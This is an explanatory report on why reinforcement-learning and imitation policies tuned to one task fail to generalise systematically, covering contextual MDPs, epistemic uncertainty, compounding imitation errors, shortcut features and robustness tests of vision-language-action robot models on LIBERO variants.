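# Systematic generalisation compared with fast policies tuned to one task

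## Policies, training distributions and kinds of generalisation

A policy is a rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions. In robotics and game playing, the rule is now usually a neural network. Engineers train the network in some range of situations, by letting it act or having it copy recorded actions, until it performs well there. Systematic generalisation is correct behaviour beyond that range, on new combinations, sizes or goals built from known parts and rules. Task-tuned policies, which are optimised for a single task in a single environment, often lack it. For example, a robot that loads one dishwasher perfectly may fail once somebody moves the dishwasher to the opposite wall. A generalist policy handles many tasks or environments.

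Many task-tuned policies are also fast, meaning that they pick each action in one pass through a network, without search or written reasoning. Speed and narrowness are separate properties, and most of the concepts below concern only how narrow or broad a policy is.

### States, rewards and contexts

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies from rewards, describes a task as a Markov decision process. Take a household robot that fetches objects and sets them on the kitchen table. The state *s* is everything about the robot and the kitchen that bears on what happens next, such as the angles of the arm and the position of the mug. An action *a* is a command to the motors. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after a given action, which for the robot amounts to the physics of the kitchen. The reward *r* is a number that the designer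 attaches to each step, say 1 when the mug reaches the table and 0 otherwise. The policy, written π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one attempt from start to finish), often with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less:

return = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. If the robot has a camera image rather than the full state, the policy takes that image, or the history of images and actions, as its input.

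This definition covers only a single environment, such as one kitchen. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) complain in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that much research in the field tested policies in exactly the environment used to train them. Talking about generalisation requires a family of environments, which their survey describes with the contextual Markov decision process, a formalism that Hallak and co-authors proposed in 2015. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) use a version in which the state has two parts, *s* = (*c*, *s*′). The context *c* stays fixed within an episode but can vary between episodes, while the sub-state *s*′ changes from step to step. In drone racing, the context would be the layout of the track. For the robot, it covers the floor plan, the objects and their starting positions, the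 grip of the floor and the request itself. The context can alter the starting states, the transition function, the observations and the reward. Only the set of available actions has to stay the same.

Some of the context may be hidden. The robot can see that the mug is on a shelf, but it cannot see how slippery the mug is. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), gravity and friction are hidden, so the agent needs a policy with memory to infer them from the results of its earlier actions.

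### The gap between training and test contexts

Kirk and colleagues describe a zero-shot test using two sets of contexts. The policy may interact only with the training contexts, and researchers then measure its expected return on the test contexts without further training. A policy with memory may still adjust its behaviour during a test episode, since this does not change the network. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with machine-generated levels, the usual protocol allows 25 million steps of training on 200 levels and then tests the policy on the full range of levels.

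The generalisation gap is the return on the training contexts minus the return on the test contexts. A robot that succeeds in 95% of attempts in its training kitchens and 60% in new ones has a gap of 35 points. A small gap can be misleading, because a robot that sends random motor commands fails everywhere and has a gap of zero, and easy test kitchens can hide a real weakness. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging policies first by their test performance and using the gap as a supplement.

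Training for the highest return can select the wrong strategy for new tasks. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map, which always works if the robot reads it correctly. With a limited number of training zoos, the robot can learn to read all their maps without error, so training selects the map. In new zoos the robot will misread some maps, and if it misreads more than one in twenty, peeking would have been better. This can happen even when the new zoos are of the same kind as the training zoos.

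### Six ways in which test conditions can differ

Whether a policy "generalises" has no answer until one says what changes. The fetching robot could meet any of the following:

| Kind of shift | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| New draws from the same distribution | Mugs at random spots on the counter | Other random spots on that counter |
| New values of a factor | Shelves 0.8 to 1.4 metres high | A shelf at 1.7 metres |
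| New combinations of familiar values | Kettles on the counter, plates on the top shelf | A kettle on the top shelf |
| Longer or larger instances | Requests for up to three objects | A request for twelve objects |
| New goals | Carry objects to the table | Carry objects from the table to the sink |
| Changed dynamics | A dry floor | A wet floor on which the wheels slip |

A new value can lie between those the robot has met in training (interpolation), such as a shelf at 1.1 metres, or beyond them (extrapolation), such as a shelf at 1.7 metres. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses a separate set of test contexts for each. Kirk and colleagues show how new combinations of values relate to this distinction, using a simulator with adjustable friction and gravity. In training, one of the two varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays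 at 1. A test with both at 0.5 pairs familiar values that never occurred together in training. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 is outside both training ranges.

They also rank kinds of generalisation by difficulty. Interpolation along an ordered factor, such as height, is probably easiest. Unseen combinations that involve an unordered factor, such as object type, come next, followed by extrapolation along an ordered factor. A value of an unordered factor that never appeared in training, such as a new type of object, is hardest. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to extrapolate successfully unless designers add prior knowledge or let the policy adapt during use.

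Distinguishing changed dynamics from the other shifts matters most for an agent with a world model, which predicts how the environment changes after an action. *Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, 2026) splits the context into behavioural rules and their physical arrangement. A robot's knowledge of how wheels grip a floor should carry over if somebody moves the table, but part of it will be wrong if somebody floods the floor, however well the robot learned it.

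The six kinds of generalisation overlap in practice. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a new goal produces new combinations of position and movement. In the simulated task Push-T, an agent pushes a block to a target pose, and in the recorded expert runs an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. In the variant Avoid-T, the agent must keep clear of the block. Each position and each movement is familiar, but the recordings contain few cases of an agent far from the block and moving away.

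### New combinations, defined by sets

The support of a distribution is the set of situations that have more than zero probability under it. For each factor *k*, let *S*ₖ be the set of values it takes in training. With *n* factors, the product *S*₁ × *S*₂ × … × *S*ₙ contains every combination of those values. The joint support *J* contains only the combinations that training covers. Following Nam and colleagues, a test case is a new combination if it lies in the product but outside *J*.

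Suppose the robot's world has 10 types of object and 10 positions, so the product has 100 pairs. Training covers 30 of them, which make up *J*. Each type appears in three positions, and each position holds three types. Every type and every position is familiar, but the other 70 pairs are new combinations. A teapot would be an eleventh type, so it would fall outside the product. If mugs on the counter drop from half of all episodes to a hundredth, the distribution shifts but its support stays the same.

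In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) conclude from this distinction that longer training or wider exploration in the same environment can help with rare pairs but not with the 70 missing ones. The environment never produces those pairs. Accuracy in training does not show how a network will handle them either, because two networks can agree on all 30 familiar pairs and disagree on the rest. Collecting data on every combination is seldom feasible, since a third factor with 10 values turns 100 combinations into 1,000.

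Nobody knows the exact support of continuous quantities such as position and speed, so Nam and colleagues estimate densities from the recorded data. One of their three checks counts a factor as familiar if at least 95% of test samples have a higher estimated density than the sparsest 1% of training samples. They use a similar threshold to estimate how much of the test data falls within the joint distribution. Some of the combinations they test are therefore rare in training rather than absent.

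*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that combinatorial generalisation has no agreed definition, and contrasts work that fixes the number of objects with the harder case in which the number varies. This report classes an instance with more objects as a longer or larger instance.

### What "systematic" means

This use of "systematic" comes from an argument about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked the view that networks of simple connected units, the forerunners of today's neural networks, could explain thought. They observed that nobody who speaks English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Somebody who had memorised a huge phrase book might, because one can learn any entry without the others. They argued that speakers understand both because sentences have parts, and "John", "loves" and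 "the girl" contribute roughly the same meaning wherever they appear. They then made the same argument for thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts must share parts as well. They expected this to hold for most animal minds too. For example, an animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

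They distinguished systematicity from productivity, the capacity to handle sentences of unlimited length. Productivity rests on an idealisation that their opponents rejected, since people only ever produce finitely many sentences. Systematicity depends only on the fact that abilities come in related groups.

Their conclusion, that the mind can be such a network only as the hardware for a symbol system, is still disputed. *Systematicity redux* states the challenge as a dilemma: a network that fails to explain systematic thought is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is no alternative to that hypothesis. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several networks proposed as answers and finds it generally unclear whether they were. Later researchers devised tests to measure systematicity, including SCAN in 2018. One can use the criterion to judge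 policies without settling the question about minds.

The criterion can require more than the set definition above. If the training data contains only "John loves the girl", "the girl" never appears in first place, so "The girl loves John" lies outside the product of the elements seen in each slot. Duan and colleagues pool elements across slots, so their definition counts the reversed sentence as a new combination of seen elements. For the robot, the equivalent is putting a bowl in a cup after training only on putting a cup in a bowl.

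Systematic generalisation also requires more than a good average score. If a test draws 90% of its attempts from the 30 familiar pairs and 10% from the 70 new ones, a robot that has memorised the familiar pairs and fails on all others scores 90%. A robot that can handle every pair but drops one object in ten, regardless of the pair, also scores 90%. Only a separate score for the new pairs distinguishes the two robots, because the first scores 0% on them and the second scores 90%.

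### Amortisation, and why speed is a separate matter

None of these definitions limits how long the agent may take to choose. An agent can plan at decision time, comparing the predicted outcomes of possible actions before it acts. Or it can rely on amortisation, which Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes as spreading computation over many problems. In each situation *x*, the problem is to find the *y* that minimises a function *f*(*y*; *x*). For the robot, *x* is the state, *y* the motor command and *f* the negative of the expected return. A conventional solver starts a new search for every *x*, whereas an amortised method trains a network once to predict the solution for any *x* from a distribution *p*(*x*), then only runs the network. In an example from image modelling, the network took 0.4 milliseconds to solve a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving them from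 scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training compute as improving the answers to all future queries, whereas inference compute allows more search or checking for one. If training takes compute *C*, and each decision takes *d* with search and *e* with the network, amortisation uses less compute in total after *C*/(*d* − *e*) decisions. *Memory-Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization* (2026) studies mixed systems, in which a network makes a first guess and a few refinement steps improve it. The experiments in *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (2020) show a trade-off between planning at each step and learning from more steps.

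Amortisation and narrowness are linked. Amos observes that fully amortised models tend to work best when the solutions are predictable and the distribution of contexts is not too large. But a network can go far against this tendency, as chess shows. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to label 15.3 billion pairs of position and move, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computation on a single thread. At about 1.5 seconds per position, that is enough search to play roughly 510 million moves. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the labels. In play, the network scores each legal move and plays the best one, without looking further ahead.

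The network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against humans on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had occurred in its training data, so memorisation cannot explain the result. Search still adds strength. In a tournament that included both, the network scored 2299 and the Stockfish version that had labelled its data scored 2711. The network generalised to new positions under the same rules of chess, and the ordinary test positions came from the same site a month later, so their distribution was nearly the same as in training.

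An agent that plans slowly can still be narrow. Nam and colleagues gave several world models the same planner, which searches over 25-step action sequences, and changed only the goal. On tasks that require contact with objects, planning succeeded less often even when the models received the exact physical state instead of images, and prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000. On tasks that involve only free movement, planning with exact states succeeded as often as before or more often.

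Mesbah and Wu trained two kinds of world model in one room of a simulated four-room building and measured their one-step predictions in the other rooms. When the models received global position and direction, errors rose in the unseen rooms, especially far outside the training range. When they received distances to nearby obstacles, errors stayed much more stable. Mesbah and Wu call the distance input an optimistic reference because it is designed to be less sensitive to changes of location. They did not measure success at a task. The rules of movement were the same in both cases, and the difference came from the input. A fast policy can use distances as input just as well as a planner can.

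## How a policy comes to depend on its training distribution

### Training reward leaves other behaviour open

A training algorithm scores a policy only in the situations that the policy meets during training. If those come from a distribution *p* over contexts, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average return:

*J*(π) = Σ *p*(*c*) · *J*(π, *c*)

Here *J*(π, *c*) is the policy's expected return in context *c*. A context with *p*(*c*) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, whatever the policy does there. On a single race track, a drone policy that has memorised one path can score as well as one that steers by the gates, but only the second will work once somebody moves the gates.

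Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a case where researchers can count the policies that fit the training reward. The policies answer multiple-choice questions labelled A to F, and the questions are the same under every label. There are 20 policies, one for each possible set of three labels, and each answers correctly under its own three and refuses under the other three. They trained a small language model to imitate a mixture of all 20, so that it acts as one of them at random on each question. The model includes the policy's name in its answer ("ADF", for instance), so researchers can see which one is active.

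Suppose further training rewards correct answers only under label A. Ten of the 20 policies answer under A and earn the full reward, but only four of those ten also answer under B. If training rewards answers under both A and B, those four policies earn the full reward, one for each possible third label. If training covers A, B and C, only one policy does, and it refuses under D, E and F.

In the experiment, the training questions carried labels A, D and F, and the model came to follow policy ADF almost every time. Its accuracy rose to about 60% under those labels and fell to zero under B, C and E. In a simpler version with two labels and two policies, training on one label raised accuracy on that label from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on the other from 40% to zero. Training on the other label had the reverse effect, so the model had not lost the ability to answer.

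Barzdukas and colleagues also used an idealised model to study training when several policies fit equally well. Policy *i* has weight *w*ᵢ in the mixture, and training adjusts a score ηᵢ that determines this weight. The score changes at the rate *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*), where *r*ᵢ is the policy's average training reward and *r̄* is the average for the whole mixture. The weights of policies with less than the highest reward shrink towards zero. Among policies that tie for the highest reward, those with more weight at the start gain faster. With label A alone, training would therefore eliminate ten policies and favour those of the remaining ten that started with more weight.

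The construction is artificial, and it leaves out any policy that answers under all six labels. It proves that a policy can earn high training reward and fail completely elsewhere, but not that ordinary training often produces such a policy.

### Uncertainty about new environments

In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, a robot zookeeper can misread the map of a new zoo even though the map shows exactly where the otters are. The robot's training does not determine how to read some new maps, so the otters' location is in effect partly hidden from it.

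Ghosh and colleagues describe this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision process in which the agent does not see the whole state. Let *D* be the evidence from training and *P*(*M* | *D*) the probability, given that evidence, that the true environment is *M*. In the epistemic POMDP, each episode begins with a random draw of one environment *M* from this distribution. The agent then acts in *M* until the episode ends, and sees the state but not which environment it is in. Their Proposition 5.1 assumes that the true environment comes from the prior distribution *P*(*M*), and gives

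return of π in the epistemic POMDP = E[ *J*_M(π) | *D* ].

The right-hand side is the expected return at test time, given the training evidence. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best one anyone could choose from that evidence. Standard reinforcement learning instead optimises the policy for the training environment, as if no uncertainty remained.

"Why Generalization in RL Is Difficult" illustrates this dependence with a guessing task. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and names one of ten classes. A correct guess ends the episode, while a wrong guess earns a reward of −1 and the agent must guess again for the same picture. On the training pictures, the best policy names the right class at once, so standard training produces a policy with one fixed answer per picture. If that answer is wrong for a new picture, the policy repeats it at every step.

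Suppose the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures, each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that repeats a wrong guess forever receives a total discounted penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. This happens for one picture in ten, so its expected penalty is 10. If an agent instead rules out each wrong guess, it makes an average of five wrong guesses when the first is wrong, including the first, even if it has no idea which of the other nine classes is right. Its expected penalty is about 0.5.

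| Strategy | Expected cost per new picture |
|---|---|
| Repeat the first guess | 10 |
| Guess at random every time | 8.3 |
| Random guesses weighted by the square root of each class's probability | 2.3 |
| Rule out each wrong guess | 0.5 |

Rahme (2022) points out in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* that even random guessing does better than repeating the same guess, because it eventually finds the right label. Without discounting, the square-root rule is the best strategy that uses no memory. Ruling out wrong guesses earns no extra reward in training, because the first guess is already right for every training image. When Ghosh and colleagues used 10,000 training images, the standard agent matched two more flexible versions in training but did worse than both on new images.

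The best policy under uncertainty may not be the best one in any particular environment. Suppose an agent without memory can stay where it is, for a reward of 0, or press one of two buttons. One button gives 1 and the other gives −2, and the agent does not know which is which. In either environment, the best action is to press the button that gives 1, but each button has an expected reward of −0.5, so the agent should stay.

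Calculating the epistemic POMDP exactly is impractical for games with image input, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated it in 2021 with LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). They drew four overlapping sets of levels from the 200 training levels of a Procgen game and trained one policy on each set. A penalty kept each policy close to a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four policies gives it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If three policies go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy goes each way half the time, whereas a simple average would go left 70% of the time. If all four go left with probability 0.9, so does the combined policy. It therefore acts more randomly where the training levels leave the best action unclear.

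LEEP had higher test returns than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish. Its generalisation gap was smaller in all four games. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's test return fell during training until it was below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. Four policies trained without the penalty outperformed PPO but not LEEP. Four policies are only a crude sample of the possible environments, but limited graphics processor memory made using more impractical.

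### Errors that compound in imitation

A policy can leave its training distribution even if nothing in the environment changes. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a network to predict an expert's action in each recorded state. When the policy is used, its own actions determine which states come next. A driving policy's mistake may bring the car close to the edge of the road, where the expert never drove, and the policy is then more likely to make another mistake.

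*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much a policy's mistakes can add to its total cost. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the states that the expert visits, and each of *T* steps has a cost between 0 and 1. The policy's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε, because there are *T* chances to make a first mistake and each can affect up to *T* steps. For ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the bound is 100, which is uninformative because 100 steps can't cost more than that. The expected cost is about 37 if every step from the first mistake onwards costs 1, but only 1 if the policy recovers at once from every mistake.

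In their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the current policy acts, the expert records what it would have done in each state the policy reached, and the next policy trains on all the data so far. If a policy has error rate ε in the states it visits itself, its extra cost is at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the largest extra cost of a single wrong action when the expert takes over afterwards. If an expert driver can quickly steer back to the middle of the road, *u* may be about 1, and the bound in the example falls from 100 to 1. But *u* can be as large as *T* if one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, and the bound is then 100 again. The error rate may also be higher than in behaviour cloning, because the policy must learn the right action in more kinds of state.

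Later work showed that quadratic growth is not inevitable, even without corrective data. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, −log π(*a* | *s*), which penalises a policy heavily for giving the expert's action a low probability. They assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that the network can represent the expert's policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's return then falls short of the expert's by at most

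8*R* · log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of candidate policies and *R* the range of the total reward. If only success at the end counts, *R* = 1 and the length of the task does not appear at all. If each step can earn a reward of 1, *R* = *T* and the shortfall grows linearly.

The proof uses the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at least once in an episode, instead of at a single step. The two pass through the same states until they first choose different actions, so this probability is the same whichever of them is acting, and one can estimate it from the expert's recordings. A policy that departs from the expert in 1% of 100-step episodes has an expected extra loss of at most 1, compared with a bound of 100 for a policy that errs in 1% of steps.

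The shortfall still grows quadratically with task length if each time step has its own parameters and every step carries a reward. In the worst case, it also grows quadratically when the expert chooses at random between actions. But most networks use the same parameters at every step, and in tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not increase the shortfall.

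Their other assumptions often fail in practice. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert that sometimes takes a wrong action by accident. If this happens in 5% of steps, only 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations are error-free. They prove that the number of demonstrations needed to match the error-free expert from recordings alone can grow exponentially with task length. If the learner can ask the same noisy expert about states the learner reaches itself, the number grows only polynomially. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that errors grew strongly with task length in behaviour cloning and less in DAgger. It suggests that this was mainly because the learner could not represent the expert's policy, not because it had too few demonstrations.

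Motor commands are also continuous, so an imitator almost never reproduces one exactly. It disagrees with the expert from the first step, and an analysis based on exact agreement does not apply. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that dampen small disturbances on their own. In the paper's construction, the recordings fit two different systems, and the corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other. The result covers imitators that react smoothly and predictably to the current state. It describes a worst case, and the walking robot of Foster and colleagues showed no such growth even though its actions were continuous.

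Robot engineers often use action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before taking another observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Simchowitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that chunking reduced compounding errors in simulation, and proves that demonstrations spread over enough different states also limit them. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds the same benefit in a policy that decides at every step from a delayed observation, and attributes it to predicting actions from past states rather than to making fewer decisions.

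*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that a policy with low imitation error can still fail in use if the demonstrations do not cover the states it reaches. A world model trained on the same demonstrations has a similar gap, because they contain few actions that the expert would not take.

### Shortcut features

Even in states that the demonstrations cover, a policy can learn to predict the right actions from the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is a good sign that the driver is still braking, so the network can predict braking from the light and ignore a pedestrian on the road. When the network drives, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so a network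 that relies on the light never starts braking.

A lower training loss does not remove such a shortcut, because the lamp really does improve predictions on the recordings. Recordings kept back for validation do not expose it either, since they contain the same correlation. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and co-authors in a realistic driving simulator, which compared policies with and without access to the car's past positions:

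| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information predicted the recorded driving better but drove worse, although the collision counts varied widely between runs. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in the Atari game Pong after they added an on-screen symbol showing the previous action.

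Large and varied datasets can contain shortcuts too. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many datasets. In a simulator, three of these policies were told to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke instead, a task from a different dataset in the collection.

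They trace this to the way researchers assemble such collections. Suppose one dataset shows certain objects from certain camera angles, and another shows different objects from different angles. The angle then reveals which objects the task involves. Xing and colleagues measure the link with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if angle and object are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no angles or objects, it equals

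4 / (*C* + 4),

where *C* adds up the variety (entropy, in bits) of angles and of objects within each dataset. With one angle and one object per dataset, *C* = 0 and the link is perfect. With two equally common angles and two equally common objects in each, *C* = 4 and the value is 0.5. With eight of each, it is 0.25.

More variety in the training data helps only if it does not create new links between tasks and incidental features such as camera angle. In one simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle. Success on new pairings of angle and task dropped to zero.

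Shortcuts also tend to be easy to learn. Xing and colleagues argue that camera images differ from one another much more than written instructions do, so networks learn from the images first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, favours a shortcut on a simple problem where the right answer depends on two inputs together.

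### Whether regularisation or a larger network is enough

Regularisation can help with these problems. It means penalties, noise or other training choices that discourage a network from fitting its data too closely. The penalty in LEEP is one example, and *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large learning rates make networks less dependent on misleading correlations. But more than one policy can fit the training data, and regularisation only changes which one a network is likely to learn. A general preference for simple policies can even favour the shortcut, since a camera angle may be easier to recognise than the meaning of an instruction.

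Adding randomness everywhere has a similar weakness. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate it with a tree of left and right turns, with the reward at either the far left or the far right end. The best policy without memory picks a side at random and keeps turning that way, so it succeeds in half of its attempts. If regularisation forces the policy to turn the wrong way at least 10% of the time at each step, its chance of success per attempt falls below 7% in a tree with 20 turns. The PPO policies that LEEP outperformed already had a general bonus for randomness.

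A larger network can help if the smaller one could not represent the expert's policy, but it does not supply missing information about new situations. Barzdukas and colleagues repeated their two-label experiment with a 27-billion-parameter model instead of a 1-billion-parameter one, and accuracy on the untrained label again fell to zero. But they had built the narrow policies into that model, so the result does not show what larger models learn on their own.

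Xing and colleagues tested π₀, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The model had already been trained on large robot datasets. They trained it further on one object filmed from one camera and a second object filmed from another, then swapped the cameras. The robot succeeded in only 20% of attempts and often carried out the task it had been trained on from that camera angle. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both cameras, raised success to 75% and stopped the robot from choosing the task by camera angle. Adding artificial images of each scene from the other camera's angle instead raised success to 55%.

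De Haan and colleagues obtained the missing information by experiment. They trained one network to act with many subsets of its inputs hidden, then found which subset was best to hide. They did this either by letting the network act and measuring its reward, or by asking an expert about the states where the network's actions varied most with the subset hidden. This worked better than dropout, a form of regularisation that hides inputs at random without testing which ones matter. It also needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger, because the expert only had to help choose from a limited number of subsets.

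## What happens to tuned robot and game policies when conditions change

Simulators let researchers measure how well trained policies work when conditions change, because they can alter one thing at a time and repeat a trial thousands of times. For robot arms, a common starting point is LIBERO, a collection of 130 simulated tasks with written instructions, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and recordings of people completing them by remote control. *DIVA* (2026) describes the standard test, which uses 40 of these tasks in four groups of ten. One group varies the target's position, another the type of object, and a third the goal within an unchanged scene. The fourth contains tasks with several steps. Vision-language-action models now succeed nearly every time. The model in *NF-VLA* (2026), for example, completed 1,967 of 2,000 trials.

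### High scores in familiar conditions

These scores are weak evidence of how the policies would perform in new conditions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects and goals as the training tasks. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice.

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) tested a deliberately limited policy, which on LIBERO represents each instruction by its own code. The policy came within one percentage point of the best published result in three of LIBERO's four task groups, but fell well short of the best on three other robot benchmarks. A high LIBERO score is therefore not evidence of general skill, although a model with general skill would also score highly.

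Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀.₅, three vision-language-action models fine-tuned on LIBERO. They changed the appearance and positions of objects, the wording of instructions, the task and the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% fell to 0% under some changes of position or task. When the positions changed, π₀.₅, the newest of the three, reached 38% in one group, while the other two scored 0%.

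The fall to 0% occurs only under some kinds of change. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 53.3% for π₀.₅ across four kinds of change, based on published LIBERO-PRO results. Its success rate was 20.8% when objects swapped positions and 0.75% when the instruction asked for a different task in the same scene. These figures imply an average of about 96% for the other two changes, reworded instructions and restyled objects, close to its standard score of 96.9%.

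In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined seven kinds of change separately, using a benchmark of 10,030 modified tasks. The table gives the average loss across the ten models they tested and the success rates of two of them. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA.

| Change | Average loss (percentage points) | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Position or angle of the outside camera | 62 | 59.7% | 15.8% |
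| Starting pose of the robot arm | 60 | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Noise or blur in the images | 40 | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Extra objects or a moved target | 30 | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Textures of the table and background | 23 | 92.4% | 78.5% |

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also disturbed the signals that pass between the robot and the model. Their 22 disturbances include blurred images, irrelevant sentences, false position readings and delayed commands, each at three strengths. They tested seven models on 40 tasks, with five trials per task in each setting. Each model therefore faced 13,200 disturbed trials and 200 undisturbed ones, for a total of 93,800 trials across all seven.

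The seven models succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed trials and in 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95% of undisturbed trials, but GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 57% of disturbed trials and AVA-VLA in 50%.

### Failures of perception

Some failures start with a policy's sensor input. OpenVLA-OFT uses a wrist camera and an external camera, and Fei and colleagues compared it with a version that uses only the external one. When they moved the external camera, which left the wrist camera's view unchanged, the two-camera version succeeded in 59.7% of trials and the external-only version in 16.8%.

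A wrist camera also helps in poor light. When Fei and colleagues blacked out all images, success fell to nearly zero, but when they blacked out only the outside camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. A model can therefore appear robust to lighting changes because they hardly affect one of its cameras.

In LIBERO-MOR, covering part of the image reduced success the most. When a patch hid between 10% and 40% of the image, the models kept on average 33% of their undisturbed success. They kept 39% when the readings of the robot hand's position were false, even though the images and the instruction were correct.

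Other disturbances affected some models far more than others. As Chen and colleagues increased motion blur from 5 to 15 pixels, π₀.₅ kept 67%, then 36%, then 0.5% of its undisturbed success. TBD-VLA kept about 68% at all three strengths. Because TBD-VLA's loss did not grow with the blur, it may come partly from something else.

The models ranked differently when readings of the robot's own joints and hand were missing. With no readings, OpenVLA-OFT, AVA-VLA and TBD-VLA kept 7% or less of their normal success rate, while the other four models did about as well as they did with occasional gaps in the readings. TBD-VLA was among the least robust models to missing readings even though it was among the most robust to blur, a difference that an overall average would hide.

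### Failures to follow the instruction

Rewording the instructions in LIBERO-Plus reduced success only slightly. The models may understand paraphrases, or they may make little use of the instruction. To test this, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often on the tasks that vary the object, but much less often on tasks with several steps.

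They also changed the requested object within the same scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to fetch the original object. When Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot made almost the same movements as before.

The scene can thus serve as a shortcut, like the camera angle in Xing and colleagues' experiments. Setting a new task in a familiar scene can expose this shortcut, but paraphrasing the instruction cannot, because the original task is still the right one.

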